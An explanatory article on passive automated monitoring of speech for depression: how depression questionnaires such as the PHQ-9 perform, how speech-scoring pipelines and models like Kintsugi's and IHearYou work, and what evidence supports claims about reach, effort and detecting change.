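# Passive Automated Monitoring of Speech for Depression: Screening Errors, Privacy and Surveillance

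## Depression screening and what passive monitoring changes

Passive automated monitoring of speech for depression uses software to estimate, from recordings of ordinary talk, whether the speaker is depressed. The speaker might be on the phone to a health insurer, chatting in the kitchen or answering a customer at work. They do not have to do anything, including answer questions about their mood. Supporters hope to find depressed people who never see a doctor or fill in a form, but monitoring also means listening in on people who are talking about something else. Short questionnaires already screen for depression tolerably well, so anyone judging a monitoring proposal first needs to know how these questionnaires work and how often they err.

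### Screening and diagnosis

"Depression" in this field usually means a major depressive episode. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommendation *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) summarises the definition in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, as at least two weeks of persistent sadness or lack of interest in everyday activities, sometimes with irritability, poor concentration, bad sleep, low energy or changes in appetite. The full criteria list nine symptoms and require at least five over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest.

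It takes further interviews to tell whether a depressive episode belongs to major depressive disorder, bipolar disorder or persistent depressive disorder, according to *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021). The USPSTF reports that 7.8% of US adults had at least one episode in 2019. The share in an episode in any given fortnight is lower, because that figure covers a whole year.

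Screening means testing people whom nobody has yet identified as possibly depressed, to decide who should get a proper assessment. A score above the cutoff is a positive screen, and the equivalent in monitoring software is a flag, but neither is a diagnosis. The USPSTF recommends screening all adults (its Canadian and British counterparts do not) and says that every positive result should lead to further assessment.

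A German trial separated screening from diagnosis. Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, had people fill in a questionnaire online. Two to five days later, interviewers tried to phone those who had scored high enough to enter the trial, and went through the diagnostic criteria with those they reached. The team counted anyone who had scored high but did not meet the criteria as a false positive.

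### The PHQ-9 and how often it errs

The questionnaire in that trial was the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9), the most common depression screening tool in general practice. Respondents rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". The total runs from 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual cutoff. The ninth item concerns thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Researchers who cannot follow up a worrying answer often drop that item and use the other eight, known as the PHQ-8, which Negeri and colleagues describe as performing virtually identically to the PHQ-9.

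A person can score 10 without being depressed. Someone in pain who sleeps badly, feels tired and has no appetite nearly every day scores 9. Trouble concentrating on several days raises the score to 10. If that person's mood and interests are intact, they are not having a major depressive episode.

Suppose a test screens 200 people for depression, and 20 of them are in a major depressive episode. *Prevalence* is the share of the group who have the condition, here 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. If it flags 17 of the 20, its sensitivity is 85%, and it misses three people. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. If it wrongly flags 27 of the other 180, it correctly leaves 153 unflagged, and its specificity is also 85%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition,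 here 17 of 44, or 39%. At 10% prevalence, a test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity is therefore wrong about most of the people it flags.

The share of a test's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common depression is in the group tested. If the same 20 depressed people are in a group of 80, the test flags 17 of them and nine people who aren't depressed, so 65% of its flags are correct. In a group of 400, the same test flags those 17 and 57 people who aren't depressed, so 23% of its flags are correct.

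The fifth term, *AUC* (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two depressed people score 14 and 9 on a questionnaire, and five others score 3, 5, 6, 8 and 11. That gives ten pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person. The depressed person scores higher in nine of them (the exception is 9 against 11), so the AUC is 0.9. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank people. It doesn't specify a threshold, the score above which the system flags someone, so a clinic cannot use it alone to predict how many false alarms to expect.

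The 85% figures in the example are the PHQ-9's measured sensitivity and specificity. Negeri and colleagues pooled individual records from 100 studies and 44,503 people. Their main analysis used the 47 studies, with 11,234 participants, in which the reference standard (the measure treated as the truth) was a semistructured interview. Trained clinicians conduct these interviews, which come closest to ordinary diagnosis. At the cutoff of 10, sensitivity was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.89) and specificity was 0.85 (0.82 to 0.87), with an AUC of 0.90. Specificity rose to 0.89 among people without an existing diagnosis or treatment, the group that screening programmes are for.

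These are averages over studies that differed a good deal, and results at a new clinic could be quite different. They also depend on the reference standard. Against fully structured interviews, which lay interviewers read out without using clinical judgement, the PHQ-9's sensitivity at the same cutoff dropped to 0.64. Negeri and colleagues attribute this to the interviews, which lead to a depression diagnosis for a substantial number of people who do not have it. When the PHQ-9 screens those people as negative, they are counted as missed cases. The measured accuracy of speech software can likewise rise or fall depending on which reference standard its makers choose.

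The PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 is not a natural boundary either. A cutoff of 5 correctly identifies 98% of people with major depression but only 53% of those without it, while a cutoff of 15 correctly identifies 52% and 96%, respectively. Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer the cutoff that maximises the sum of these two percentages.

### What makes monitoring passive

Monitoring is passive when the software analyzes speech that people produced for reasons other than screening. Someone filling out a questionnaire, by contrast, knows roughly what it is for, reads each symptom and decides what to admit.

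Prompted recording lies in between. A person spends a minute answering a question from an app or a nurse, such as "How was your day?", and software analyses the reply. The speaker has to stop to produce a sample, so this isn't passive, even though nobody ticks a box about symptoms. In *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark*, for example, 284 people installed ReMAP, a German research app, on their own phones. Once a week, at a random time of day, it prompted them to speak freely for one to three minutes about how they had felt in the past week. Companies also sell voice tools, and Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested one from Kintsugi Mindful Wellness in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Depression*.

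The difference between prompted and passively monitored speech affects the evidence as well as consent. People answering a question about their week talk about their week, usually alone and close to the microphone, while people calling about a bill may say nothing about how they feel and may have a television on in the background. Good results on answers to a mood question therefore don't show that a system works on calls about bills, which has to be tested separately. A prompt also gives the speaker an obvious moment to say no.

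Researchers who study phone and sensor data use "passive" a little differently, to describe readings that a device collects by itself. They call questionnaire answers "active". One study in the review *Digital Phenotyping for Monitoring Mental Disorders* followed 31 college students with depression, whose phones logged location, social and heart rate information while the students filled in two questionnaires every hour. The students had installed the app themselves. Passive collection in this sense saves people effort and can be done with their knowledge.

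### The 2018 MIT study

In 2018, Alhanai, Ghassemi and Glass observed in *Detecting Depression with Audio/Text Sequence Modeling of Interviews* that depressed people often cannot get to a professional because of mobility, cost or lack of motivation. "Passive automated monitoring of human communication may address these constraints", they wrote. An MIT News article, *Model can more naturally detect depression in conversations*, went further, describing possible phone apps that would monitor a user's text and voice for distress and send alerts. In it, Alhanai spoke of wanting to deploy such a model "in any regular conversation".

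The team analysed recordings of research interviews with 142 people undergoing depression screening. Each person talked with a virtual agent, an on-screen interviewer that a human operated. The agent had 170 prompts, from "How are you?" to whether the person considered themselves an introvert. The labels came from the PHQ-8, and 28 people counted as depressed. The researchers trained their model on 107 of the participants and tested it on the other 35.

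Earlier systems had often relied on knowing which question a person was answering, but the MIT model did not. It looked for patterns across the sequence of answers, using both sound and text. The best version found 83% of the depressed people in the test group, and 71% of the people it flagged were depressed. (These figures are recall and precision, also called sensitivity and positive predictive value.) With 35 people, one changed classification moves such numbers by several points, and Glass called the work a "very encouraging" pilot. The model needed about seven question-and-answer exchanges to make a prediction from text and about 30 from audio.

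So the model did not need the questions, which was a technical step forward. But an interviewer had still asked them in a session meant to assess distress, so the study could not show how the model would perform on casual conversation, such as two friends discussing a holiday.

Most later research has the same limitation. Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, reviewed 37 evaluations of software that works from the voice alone. Eleven used structured clinical interviews, ten had people read aloud, thirteen mixed several tasks, and three used spontaneous speech from outside a structured protocol. The review covers only studies in which a clinician had assessed the participants. This leaves out the collection of interviews that the MIT team used, but including it would only increase the number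 of evaluations based on interviews.

Researchers were late to try passive monitoring in doctors' surgeries, although these are an obvious place for it. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, published in April 2026, was, as far as its authors knew, the first attempt to detect depression automatically from unscripted recordings of primary care visits. When a paper or a vendor calls a system passive, the word usually describes the intended use rather than the speech it was tested on, so it is worth checking which is meant.

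### Four settings

Most possible uses of passive monitoring fall into four settings. These differ in the operator (the organisation that runs the monitoring and receives its output) and in whose voices the microphone picks up.

Some of the best evidence comes from recorded health-service calls. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, ran software over 2,007 existing recordings of calls between case managers and members of a US health plan, who had agreed to recording for quality and training purposes. The case managers had administered the PHQ-9 aloud during the calls, so annotators located those passages and the team removed them before the analysis. Even with the passages removed, the calls were a relatively easy test, because about four in five were with mental health case managers, and much of the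 remaining talk was presumably about how the member was coping.

MIT News imagined a phone app that could analyse calls or voice messages as the owner goes about the day. ReMAP shows that people will install an app that records their speech for depression research, but that app records them only when they answer a prompt.

An always-on home device, such as a smart speaker with its microphone open, would capture the most speech but has the least evidence to support its use. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found three evaluations with naturalistic recordings, two from telephone interviews and one from WhatsApp voice messages, and none from an always-on home device. In a shared home, the device would also record bystanders, people it is not screening, such as partners, children and guests.

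An employer or school might monitor people over whom it already has power. Tani, Takao and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an objective early detection model for depressive symptoms*, tried this with the written consent of staff at a Japanese call centre. They approached 240 operators, 65 responded, and 62 had usable recordings. Software analysed their ordinary customer calls over twelve weeks, and the researchers tested whether the results predicted scores on a depression questionnaire a month later. One of the software's 22 measures concerned the customer's emotions, and the researchers left it out of their model.

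## How software turns a conversation into a depression score

Passive monitoring usually uses a chain of programs, each working on the previous one's output. Karlin and colleagues tested a health-plan system that first worked out who was speaking when. It then transcribed the call, blanked out identifying details, scored the sound and the transcript separately, and combined the two scores. A mistake early in the chain can distort the final score without making it look unusual.

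Suppose Ruth phones her health plan about a bill. In a two-minute call, she talks for 50 seconds, the agent talks for 45 and the line is silent for 20. In the remaining five seconds, her husband, who is putting up a shelf behind her, says "I give up, I can't do this any more." The table uses invented figures to show how a system of this kind would process the call.

| Step | What exists afterwards |
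|---|---|
| Capturing audio | A 120-second recording: 1.92 million numbers, at 16,000 per second |
| Detecting speech | 100 seconds of speech, with start and end times |
| Separating speakers | A list of turns: 45 seconds for the agent and 55 for "Ruth", five of them her husband's |
| Transcribing | About 250 words, each with a time and a speaker |
| Removing identifying details | The same transcript with placeholders for Ruth's name and member number, and noise over those moments in the audio |
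| Scoring the sound | An estimated PHQ-8 score of 11 |
| Scoring the words | An estimated PHQ-8 score of 10 |
| Combining the scores | 10.4, with 40% of the weight on sound and 60% on words |
| Applying a threshold of 10 | A flag |

Without the husband's remark, the language score would have been 8 and the combined score 9.2, too low to trigger a flag.

### Finding the right person's speech

The operator first chooses where the microphone goes and how many channels to record. A phone system can store each end of the line separately, which shows whether Ruth or the agent is talking, although Ruth's channel would also pick up her husband. A smart speaker or a recorder on a doctor's desk usually mixes everyone's voices together. Bad audio rarely stops the process. If the microphone is muffled, later programs may treat the muffling as a property of the person's voice.

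Next, a speech detector keeps the parts of the recording that contain speech and discards the rest. If it is too lenient, it counts the television as speech, and if it is too strict, it discards quiet speech, even though quietness may be a sign of depression. Pauses can be a sign too, so the software has to measure them before discarding the silence.

Speaker separation, or diarization, cuts the speech into short stretches, computes a numerical summary of the voice in each and groups similar ones. Another program then decides which group is the patient or customer. Developers must decide whether to fix the number of speakers in advance. If they fix it at two, anything Ruth's husband says is put into one of the two groups. If they leave it open, the software may split Ruth's speech into two groups when her voice changes. Karlin and colleagues dropped recordings in which the software found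 only one speaker or more than two. They still estimated that about 3% of the calls they analysed should have been left out, for reasons such as voicemail or an interpreter on the line.

Colonel, Katzman and colleagues (2026), in *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings*, measured how much speech software assigns to the wrong speaker. They used standard open software to silence one speaker in 48 two-person psychiatric recordings, then had people listen for what remained. Some of the clinician's speech remained in 39 recordings and some of the patient's in 43. The amounts were small, with a median of 7.5 seconds for clinicians and 23 for patients in sessions averaging 42 minutes, but a few seconds matter much more in a call as short as Ruth's. The annotators also ignored interjections such as "mm-hmm". The researchers say that separating speakers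 is difficult because interjections overlap with the other person's speech, clinicians and patients copy each other's tone, and a patient's voice shifts with their mood.

They also used language models to find the leftovers. The best combination found 87% of them, but two thirds of its alarms were false. Adding audio to the transcript made little difference.

A clinician's speech is a particular problem because it contains information about the patient. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, a language model ranked patients about as well from the clinician's half of the conversation as from the patient's half. A doctor who suspects depression may ask about sleep or mood, so the software could partly be detecting what the doctor has already noticed. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, found much less information in the interviewer's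 side of 189 research interviews, where the interviewer worked from set questions.

### Transcribing and removing details

A system that scores words needs a transcript. The operator chooses the speech recogniser, where it runs and whether it keeps hesitations and repeated words, which a tidy transcript omits. A transcription error often still reads as a normal sentence. If Ruth says she is not worried and the recogniser drops the "not", she appears in the transcript as saying that she is.

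The usual measure of transcription errors is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken. In the primary care recordings, it was 45% on the 92 visits that had manual transcripts. The researchers think this figure overstates the errors, partly because the manual transcripts contained placeholders and notes. Language scoring can still work despite many errors because it draws on the whole transcript, but it doesn't always. When Lin replaced manual transcripts with automatic ones, 5% of the screening decisions typically changed, and 37% changed in the worst case.

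Karlin and colleagues removed identifying details with two Amazon programs, one for personal information and one for health information. The operator has to decide what counts as identifying. A program may miss a street name that the recogniser misspelled, or remove too much and delete the name of Ruth's antidepressant. The software must also not count blanked-out audio as a long pause. Even with these details removed, Ruth's voice can still identify her.

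### What depression does to the voice

Speaking requires precise movements of the chest, vocal folds, tongue and lips. According to Muntean-Codrea and colleagues, depression disturbs brain circuits that control movement and emotion, which slows and weakens those movements. Speech becomes slower, quieter and less precisely articulated, with longer pauses. Pitch also varies less, so the voice sounds flat. The longer pauses may reflect slower thinking and difficulty starting to speak.

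Researchers also measure *jitter* and *shimmer*, small variations in timing and loudness from one vocal-fold vibration to the next. Both may rise when someone is tired and has less control over their voice. None of these changes is specific to depression. Ruth could sound flat because she has a cold or has explained the same bill to three agents.

Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so speakers have less freedom to vary it with their mood. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* that pitch cues learned from English are likely to fail in Mandarin.

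Hand-built feature sets turn such ideas into fixed measurements. Tao and colleagues calculate 16 values, including energy, pitch and measures of the sound spectrum, for each 25-millisecond slice of speech, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds. They also calculate how fast each value is changing, which makes 32 numbers per slice. Ruth's hypothetical 55 seconds would produce roughly 176,000 numbers, which a classifier must turn into one score. Hand-built features were the most common type in Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review, used in 57% of the evaluations. Their main advantage is that someone can check whether a high score came from long pauses or from something else.

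A pretrained speech encoder is a neural network that has learned its own measurements by processing a great deal of speech, and it turns new audio into lists of numbers. Wav2vec 2.0 learned by filling in hidden stretches of recordings, while Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, learned by transcribing 680,000 hours of audio. Developers fine-tune an encoder by attaching a smaller network and training on recordings that come with questionnaire scores. The health-plan system used wav2vec 2.0 this way, scoring segments of a call and then merging the results. Encoders can detect patterns that nobody thought to measure, but the numbers they produce are unlabelled, so it is hard to tell whether a score reflects slow speech or a cheap phone.

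### Scoring the words

The simplest language scores count words from fixed lists. In the primary care study, depressed patients used less positive language and more words like "I" and "me". These counts need a lot of text, and 50 seconds of talk about a bill may contain hardly any relevant words.

Neural text models also use word order and context. Many older ones accept only about 512 word pieces at a time, while the transcripts of primary care visits averaged 2,374. Developers can split a transcript into chunks and average the results, but this may separate an answer from its question.

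Karlin and colleagues' system used Longformer, a model designed for long texts. Standard models compare every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Longformer compares each word mainly with its neighbours, sometimes skipping words to reach further, and passes information along the text through successive layers. The company behind the system fine-tuned the model on transcripts with known PHQ scores. It gave the model both sides of the conversation, which helps with context. "I can't do this any more" means something different after "How are you coping?" than after "Please read me the number on your card."

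Much of the 2026 work skips this training and prompts a large language model instead. In the primary care study, the researchers told a model to act as an experienced psychiatrist and rate the risk of depression from 0 (low) to 1 (high). *Reading between the Lines* (2026) has models rate 20 qualities of a person's language, including pessimism and lack of energy. *EmoTrack* (2026) estimates each PHQ-8 symptom from a counselling session and the previous session, if there was one.

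Lin found that such scores depend heavily on the instructions. He made 880 versions of the same test by combining 11 models with different wordings, answer formats and ways of reading the answers. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. The share fell by 27 points when he told the models to count only symptoms that people explicitly reported. A supplier that changes the prompt or updates the model therefore needs to check the system again.

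### Combining the scores and applying the threshold

Karlin and colleagues combined the two scores as a weighted average, using the weight that worked best on their development calls. A weight chosen on calls about mental health may give the words too much influence in a call about a bill. Other systems combine the numbers from the sound and the text earlier and use a final network to produce one score.

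The threshold turns that score into a decision. The questionnaire's cutoff of 10 may not suit the software, even when the software reports its results on the PHQ scale. Lin compared two language models that ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. At a cutoff of 10, one flagged 24% of people and the other flagged 80%, although only 30% had scored 10 or higher on the questionnaire. Reasonably accurate versions of the test disagreed on 40% of people. Resetting the thresholds with questionnaire scores from 40 people reduced this to 20%.

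Developers can also set two thresholds and call any score between them indeterminate. Ruth's score of 10.4 might then lead to no decision. With one threshold, she is flagged in the same way as someone who scored 20. If the operator has deleted the recording and transcript, nobody can discover that her husband was the one giving up.

### The open Kintsugi model

Kintsugi, a voice-screening company, has closed and made its work public, as its founder Grace Chang announced in *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*. The released model differs from the one Mazur and colleagues tested, a four-layer network according to *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025), so results for the older model don't carry over to it.

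*Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) describes Kintsugi's new model, which takes at least 30 seconds of speech, splits it into 30-second chunks and runs each chunk through two encoders from the small English version of Whisper. The first encoder learned to predict questionnaire scores from sound. The second learned to predict, from the audio alone, the 768 numbers that a text model produced from the transcript. A small network combines the output of both encoders into a depression score and an anxiety score. The depression score has its own scale, on which Kintsugi sets the cutoffs at −0.6699 for "mild to moderate" and −0.2908 for "severe".

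The company collected about 863 hours of speech from about 35,000 people and trained the model on 688.5 hours from 23,743 of them, keeping the rest for validation and testing. Participants recorded themselves talking for one to three minutes about a subject such as a favourite holiday or sport, and were told to avoid background noise. The model's documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, restricts it to recordings of one person speaking English. Software would first have to separate the speakers on Ruth's call, and the result would still differ a good deal from the training data.

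The documentation also misleadingly says that the model uses only acoustic properties, not what people say. The model needs no transcript, but half of it was trained to imitate a program that had one. Abramenko and colleagues tested how much the words matter by cloning the voices from 590 recordings and having every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Some of that drop may come from the cloning itself, but the researchers conclude that language contributes substantially. An operator therefore could not honestly tell callers that the software ignores their words.

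The intended uses also include "continuous monitoring", but the training data give little reason to expect the model to track changes in one person's depression. Each person made all their recordings within a few minutes, so the model never had an example of the same person both depressed and well. The training also penalised it for giving two clips of the same voice different scores. The anxiety score adds little, because its correlation with the depression score is 0.999, compared with about 0.85 between the two questionnaires.

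### IHearYou

*IHearYou* (Länzlinger, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach. Its system uses hand-built features, links them to the diagnostic criteria and compares each person's speech with how that person usually speaks. The system, designed for homes, does all the analysis on a local computer so that raw audio need not leave the house.

The software detects speech, measures it in 25-millisecond slices and summarises the results over ten seconds. For each feature, such as pitch variation, it then subtracts the person's usual value and divides by how much that feature normally varies for them. Suppose Ruth's pitch variation is usually 30 hertz, with a standard deviation of 5, and falls to 20. The result is (20 − 30) / 5 = −2. Because flatter pitch is associated with depression, the system reverses the sign and adds 2 to the evidence for the relevant symptoms.

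To stop one bad moment from setting off an alarm, the system blends each new symptom score with the old one:

new smoothed score = (1 − β) × latest score + β × old smoothed score

If β is 0.9 and the smoothed score starts at 0, a single reading of 2 raises it to 0.2, and ten in a row raise it to about 1.3. A symptom counts as present once its smoothed score passes a threshold. The final signal follows the diagnostic rule, which requires at least five of nine symptoms.

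If someone is already depressed when they install the system, their baseline would reflect that depression. Länzlinger and colleagues use PHQ-9 answers to adjust the baseline, so the design still depends on a questionnaire.

The links between voice measures and symptoms are not equally plausible. Slow speech is plausible evidence of slowed movement, but the 2025 version also links voice measures to changes in appetite and gives every link the same weight. *Towards Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026), a shorter account, reports that the framework currently covers four of the nine symptoms. The final signal requires five, so in that version voice alone could never trigger it.

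The team has not tested IHearYou in a home. They analysed 64 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, the collection the MIT researchers also used, for links between speech features and slowed or restless movement and poor concentration. The links with flatter pitch, longer pauses and slower speech were mostly in the expected direction, but no link remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

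A trial with continuous audio used a "depressed" and a "non-depressed" recording, both made by joining clips of one speaker. The clips came from a collection that Dupuis describes in *Toronto emotional speech set (TESS)*. Two actresses say "Say the word" followed by a target word in seven acted emotions, which include sadness but not depression. In the trial, the scores rose as slow, flat speech continued, and a MacBook Pro kept up with the audio.

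## What passive monitoring could add to a questionnaire

Even if passive monitoring worked as designed, it would be worth having only if it did something a short questionnaire cannot. Supporters say it would reach more people, take less effort, identify people who don't report their symptoms, detect changes between appointments and compare each person with their own past. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

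### Reaching more people

The argument about reach usually starts with a low screening rate. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides promoting the company's software, says that only 4% of US primary care visits include screening, but gives no source. The figure probably comes from *National Rates and Patterns of Depression Screening in Primary Care* (Akincigil and Matthews, 2017), which found a rate of 4.2% in a national survey of 33,653 visits in 2012 and 2013. The study excluded patients who already had a depression diagnosis or had come in because of depression.

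That figure is old, and it measures screening per visit, not per patient. If every patient saw a doctor four times a year and filled in one questionnaire, everyone would be screened annually, but the rate per visit would be only 25%. Akincigil and Matthews doubt that this difference matters much, because the rate was 4.7% when established patients came in for the first time in a year. Still, someone with four visits and an independent 4.2% chance of screening at each would have about a 16% chance of being screened over the year.

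Healthy People 2030's *Increase the proportion of primary care visits*, which tracks a US government health target, gives a more recent and higher rate of 9.1% of visits in 2019. Both rates come from a survey form with a checkbox for depression screening, so they miss visits where the doctor asks about mood but doesn't tick the box.

Counting people gives a very different result. *Missed Opportunities for Depression Screening and Treatment in the United States* (Kato, Borsky and colleagues, 2018) used survey answers from 1,852 adults aged 35 and over to estimate that 48.6% of this age group had either been asked about their mood by a health professional in the past year or received mental health treatment. The researchers think their broad question probably overstates formal screening. *Improving Depression Management in Primary Care* reports that the official screening measure at federally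 qualified health centers, clinics that mainly serve poorer patients, rose from 64% in 2020 to 74% in 2024. This measure counts patients, and those who screen positive must also have a follow-up plan.

Many people go unscreened, but a clinic should work out its own screening rate before accepting anyone's estimate of the gain. Kintsugi says in its slides that even if the software gives no clear answer for 35% of patients, usable results for the other 65% would be a 15-fold improvement on a 4% screening rate. The improvement on the 2019 rate would be about sevenfold. Both calculations assume that the software runs at every visit and that no patient refuses.

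Clinics can also screen more people without monitoring their speech. *Equitability of Depression Screening After Implementation of General Adult Screening* describes six primary care practices that introduced the PHQ-2, which consists of the PHQ-9's questions on low mood and loss of interest. They screened 40.5% of eligible patients in the last four months of 2017 and 88.8% in 2019, so monitoring software could reach few additional patients there.

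Passive monitoring could add more among people whom doctors tend to overlook. Akincigil and Matthews found that African American patients were half as likely as white patients to be screened. Software that runs at every visit doesn't depend on a doctor thinking of depression, although it helps these patients only if it works on their speech. It also can't screen people who don't visit. In Kato and colleagues' survey, 36% of the people whom nobody had assessed hadn't seen their doctor in the past year.

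### Saving effort

Software that runs in the background of a telehealth visit, which Kintsugi's slides describe as "frictionless" and "invisible to the patient", would save most patients little effort. *Improving Depression Management in Primary Care* describes a practice where a medical assistant asks the two PHQ-2 questions at annual appointments, and only patients with a positive result go on to the PHQ-9. Across the paper's six practices, about 6% of the patients screened had a positive result.

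Whether the software saves staff time depends on how much follow-up its results require. The slides describe its output as "a gentle cue for the clinician to explore further", and exploring further takes time. Suppose the software analyses 100 visits, gives no clear answer for 35 and flags another 20. Staff who want to screen everyone and check the flags still have to question 55 people, whereas without the software they would ask all 100 two questions.

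A fairer comparison for passive monitoring is a questionnaire that the clinic sends by text message or through its patient portal. Such a questionnaire takes no appointment time, can go to people who haven't booked a visit and is scored automatically. In *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark*, Emden and colleagues had participants answer the 21 questions of the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI) in the ReMAP app each week, and used the scores as the ground truth for their speech models to predict.

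The weakness of sending a questionnaire by message is that people ignore messages. A clinic can measure this cheaply by sending the questionnaire to its patients for a month, with a reminder, and counting who replies. The only additional people monitoring could reach are those who don't reply but do talk to the service. If most patients reply, this group may be too small to justify recording everyone.

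People may not prefer passive monitoring just because it takes less effort. Half of the ReMAP participants contributed no more than two voice diaries, which suggests that many people tire of recording themselves on request, but they might still prefer that to having software analyse their phone calls. Most operators at the Japanese call centre didn't respond when researchers asked to analyse their calls, though people ignore invitations for many reasons. A lack of objections doesn't show that patients accept monitoring if they don't know the software is there. To learn what patients prefer, a clinic would have to describe both options, including who sees the results, and let them choose.

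### Finding people who do not report symptoms

Some depressed people understate their symptoms on a questionnaire, or blame them on tiredness or age. Software that detected depression from their speech would identify people the questionnaire misses. But developers usually train and test the software on questionnaire scores, so it may miss the same people.

Suppose Tom has been depressed for a month but tells himself he is just tired, and scores 4 on the PHQ-9. If his recording is in the training data, it is labeled "not depressed", and training pushes the model to give voices like his a low score. If his recording is in the test data and the model flags him, the flag counts as a false alarm. A model that matched the questionnaire perfectly would miss everyone the questionnaire misses, including Tom.

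A model can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. If only a few people among thousands under-report their symptoms, the model will learn mostly from those who answered frankly, and may still recognise depression in an under-reporter's slow, flat speech. This is less likely when under-reporting follows a pattern. For example, if older men routinely play down their symptoms, the model may learn to classify depressed older men as healthy. Testing the model against the same questionnaire can't distinguish these two cases.

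*Depression Markers in Speech* (2026) notes that most past work measured volunteers' depression severity with self-report questionnaires. Some researchers use diagnoses instead. In *Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared depressed outpatients at a Chinese psychiatric hospital with people from the community, and psychiatrists diagnosed both groups. Diagnoses are better labels, but people who attend a psychiatric clinic have usually already told somebody that something is wrong.

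The same problem affects *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* (Otani, Aguiar and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on the sound of everyday voice messages from 86 Brazilians. The 45 patients had sent theirs to their doctors or the doctors' secretaries while they had symptoms, and the 41 healthy volunteers chose messages from their daily lives. The researchers then tested the models on 74 other people, 33 of whom had depression according to a structured interview. These people recorded messages on request, counting from 1 to 10 and describing their past week, so the test wasn't passive.

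From descriptions of the past week, the best of seven models correctly classified 33 of 36 women but only 27 of 36 men. On the counting task, the best result for men was 28 of 35. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers picked the best models after seeing the test results. They think the gap between the sexes probably reflects the training data, which included 37 depressed women and only eight depressed men. In Kato and colleagues' survey, men were also less likely than women to have had an assessment, so the models did worse on a group that existing screening already tends to miss.

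Every depressed person in the WhatsApp study was already a patient. The results therefore can't show whether the models would find Tom.

To show that passive monitoring adds something to a questionnaire, researchers would have to give diagnostic interviews to people who scored low on the questionnaire. They could recruit ordinary patients or callers, run the software on their everyday speech and have interviewers assess the low scorers without knowing the software's output. The software would need to flag a larger share of the depressed low scorers than of the other low scorers, because even software that flagged 15% of low scorers at random would find about 15% of the depressed people the questionnaire had missed.

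Such a study would be large. If 10% of people are depressed, the PHQ-9's 85% sensitivity and specificity mean that 780 of every 1,000 people would score below 10, and only 15 of those 780 would be depressed. To find 60 depressed people among the low scorers, researchers would need to interview about 3,100 of them. They could reduce the work by interviewing all the low scorers whom the software flags and a random sample of the rest. Even then, they would miss anyone who also hid their symptoms from the interviewer.

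Kintsugi's slides report a comparison with clinicians' interviews, which avoids assuming that a questionnaire is correct. But a buyer who hopes to find people like Tom should ask for the results among people with low PHQ-9 scores, because good overall accuracy could come entirely from people whom the questionnaire would have found anyway.

### Noticing changes between appointments

Someone who fills in a questionnaire at an annual check-up may become depressed a month later. *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression* argues that even a diagnostic interview every two weeks might detect a new episode weeks late, and that catching early signs of relapse may require daily measurement. Few people will fill in a long form every day for years, so daily measurement is probably the most promising use of passive monitoring.

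Passive monitoring requires software that can detect change in one person, which is harder than telling depressed people from healthy ones. In the ReMAP diaries, people who talked mainly about distress and treatment had an average BDI score of 13, while those who talked mainly about teaching averaged 2. A model could use this difference to rank people quite well and still give each of them nearly the same score every week.

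Emden and colleagues tried to predict BDI scores, which run from 0 to 63, from the words and the sound of spoken diaries. They had 3,151 diaries from 128 people with current or past depression and 156 without. Always guessing the average score gave a typical error of 6.2 points. The best single model of the words reduced this to 4.7, and combining two such models reduced it to 4.4. The best model of the sound reduced it only to 5.5. Individual predictions could be much further off. The middle 95% of errors ran from about 12 points too high to 13 too low, which is enough to confuse minimal with moderate depression.

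For people with at least ten diaries, the researchers also built personal models to predict week-to-week change. These were barely better than chance at detecting a worsening of 3 or 5 points, and modestly better than chance at 7. Emden and colleagues call the results "negative but informative", but still suggest using speech to flag a worsening of 7 to 10 points, for which their evidence is thin. The diaries were also answers to a prompt rather than everyday talk.

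Smaller studies are more encouraging. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* describes an earlier study in which 35 patients gave weekly speech samples over an automated phone line for six weeks. Patients whose depression improved began to speak faster, with shorter pauses and more varied pitch, while the others did not. However, a later analysis of the same data linked lower depression severity to less varied pitch.

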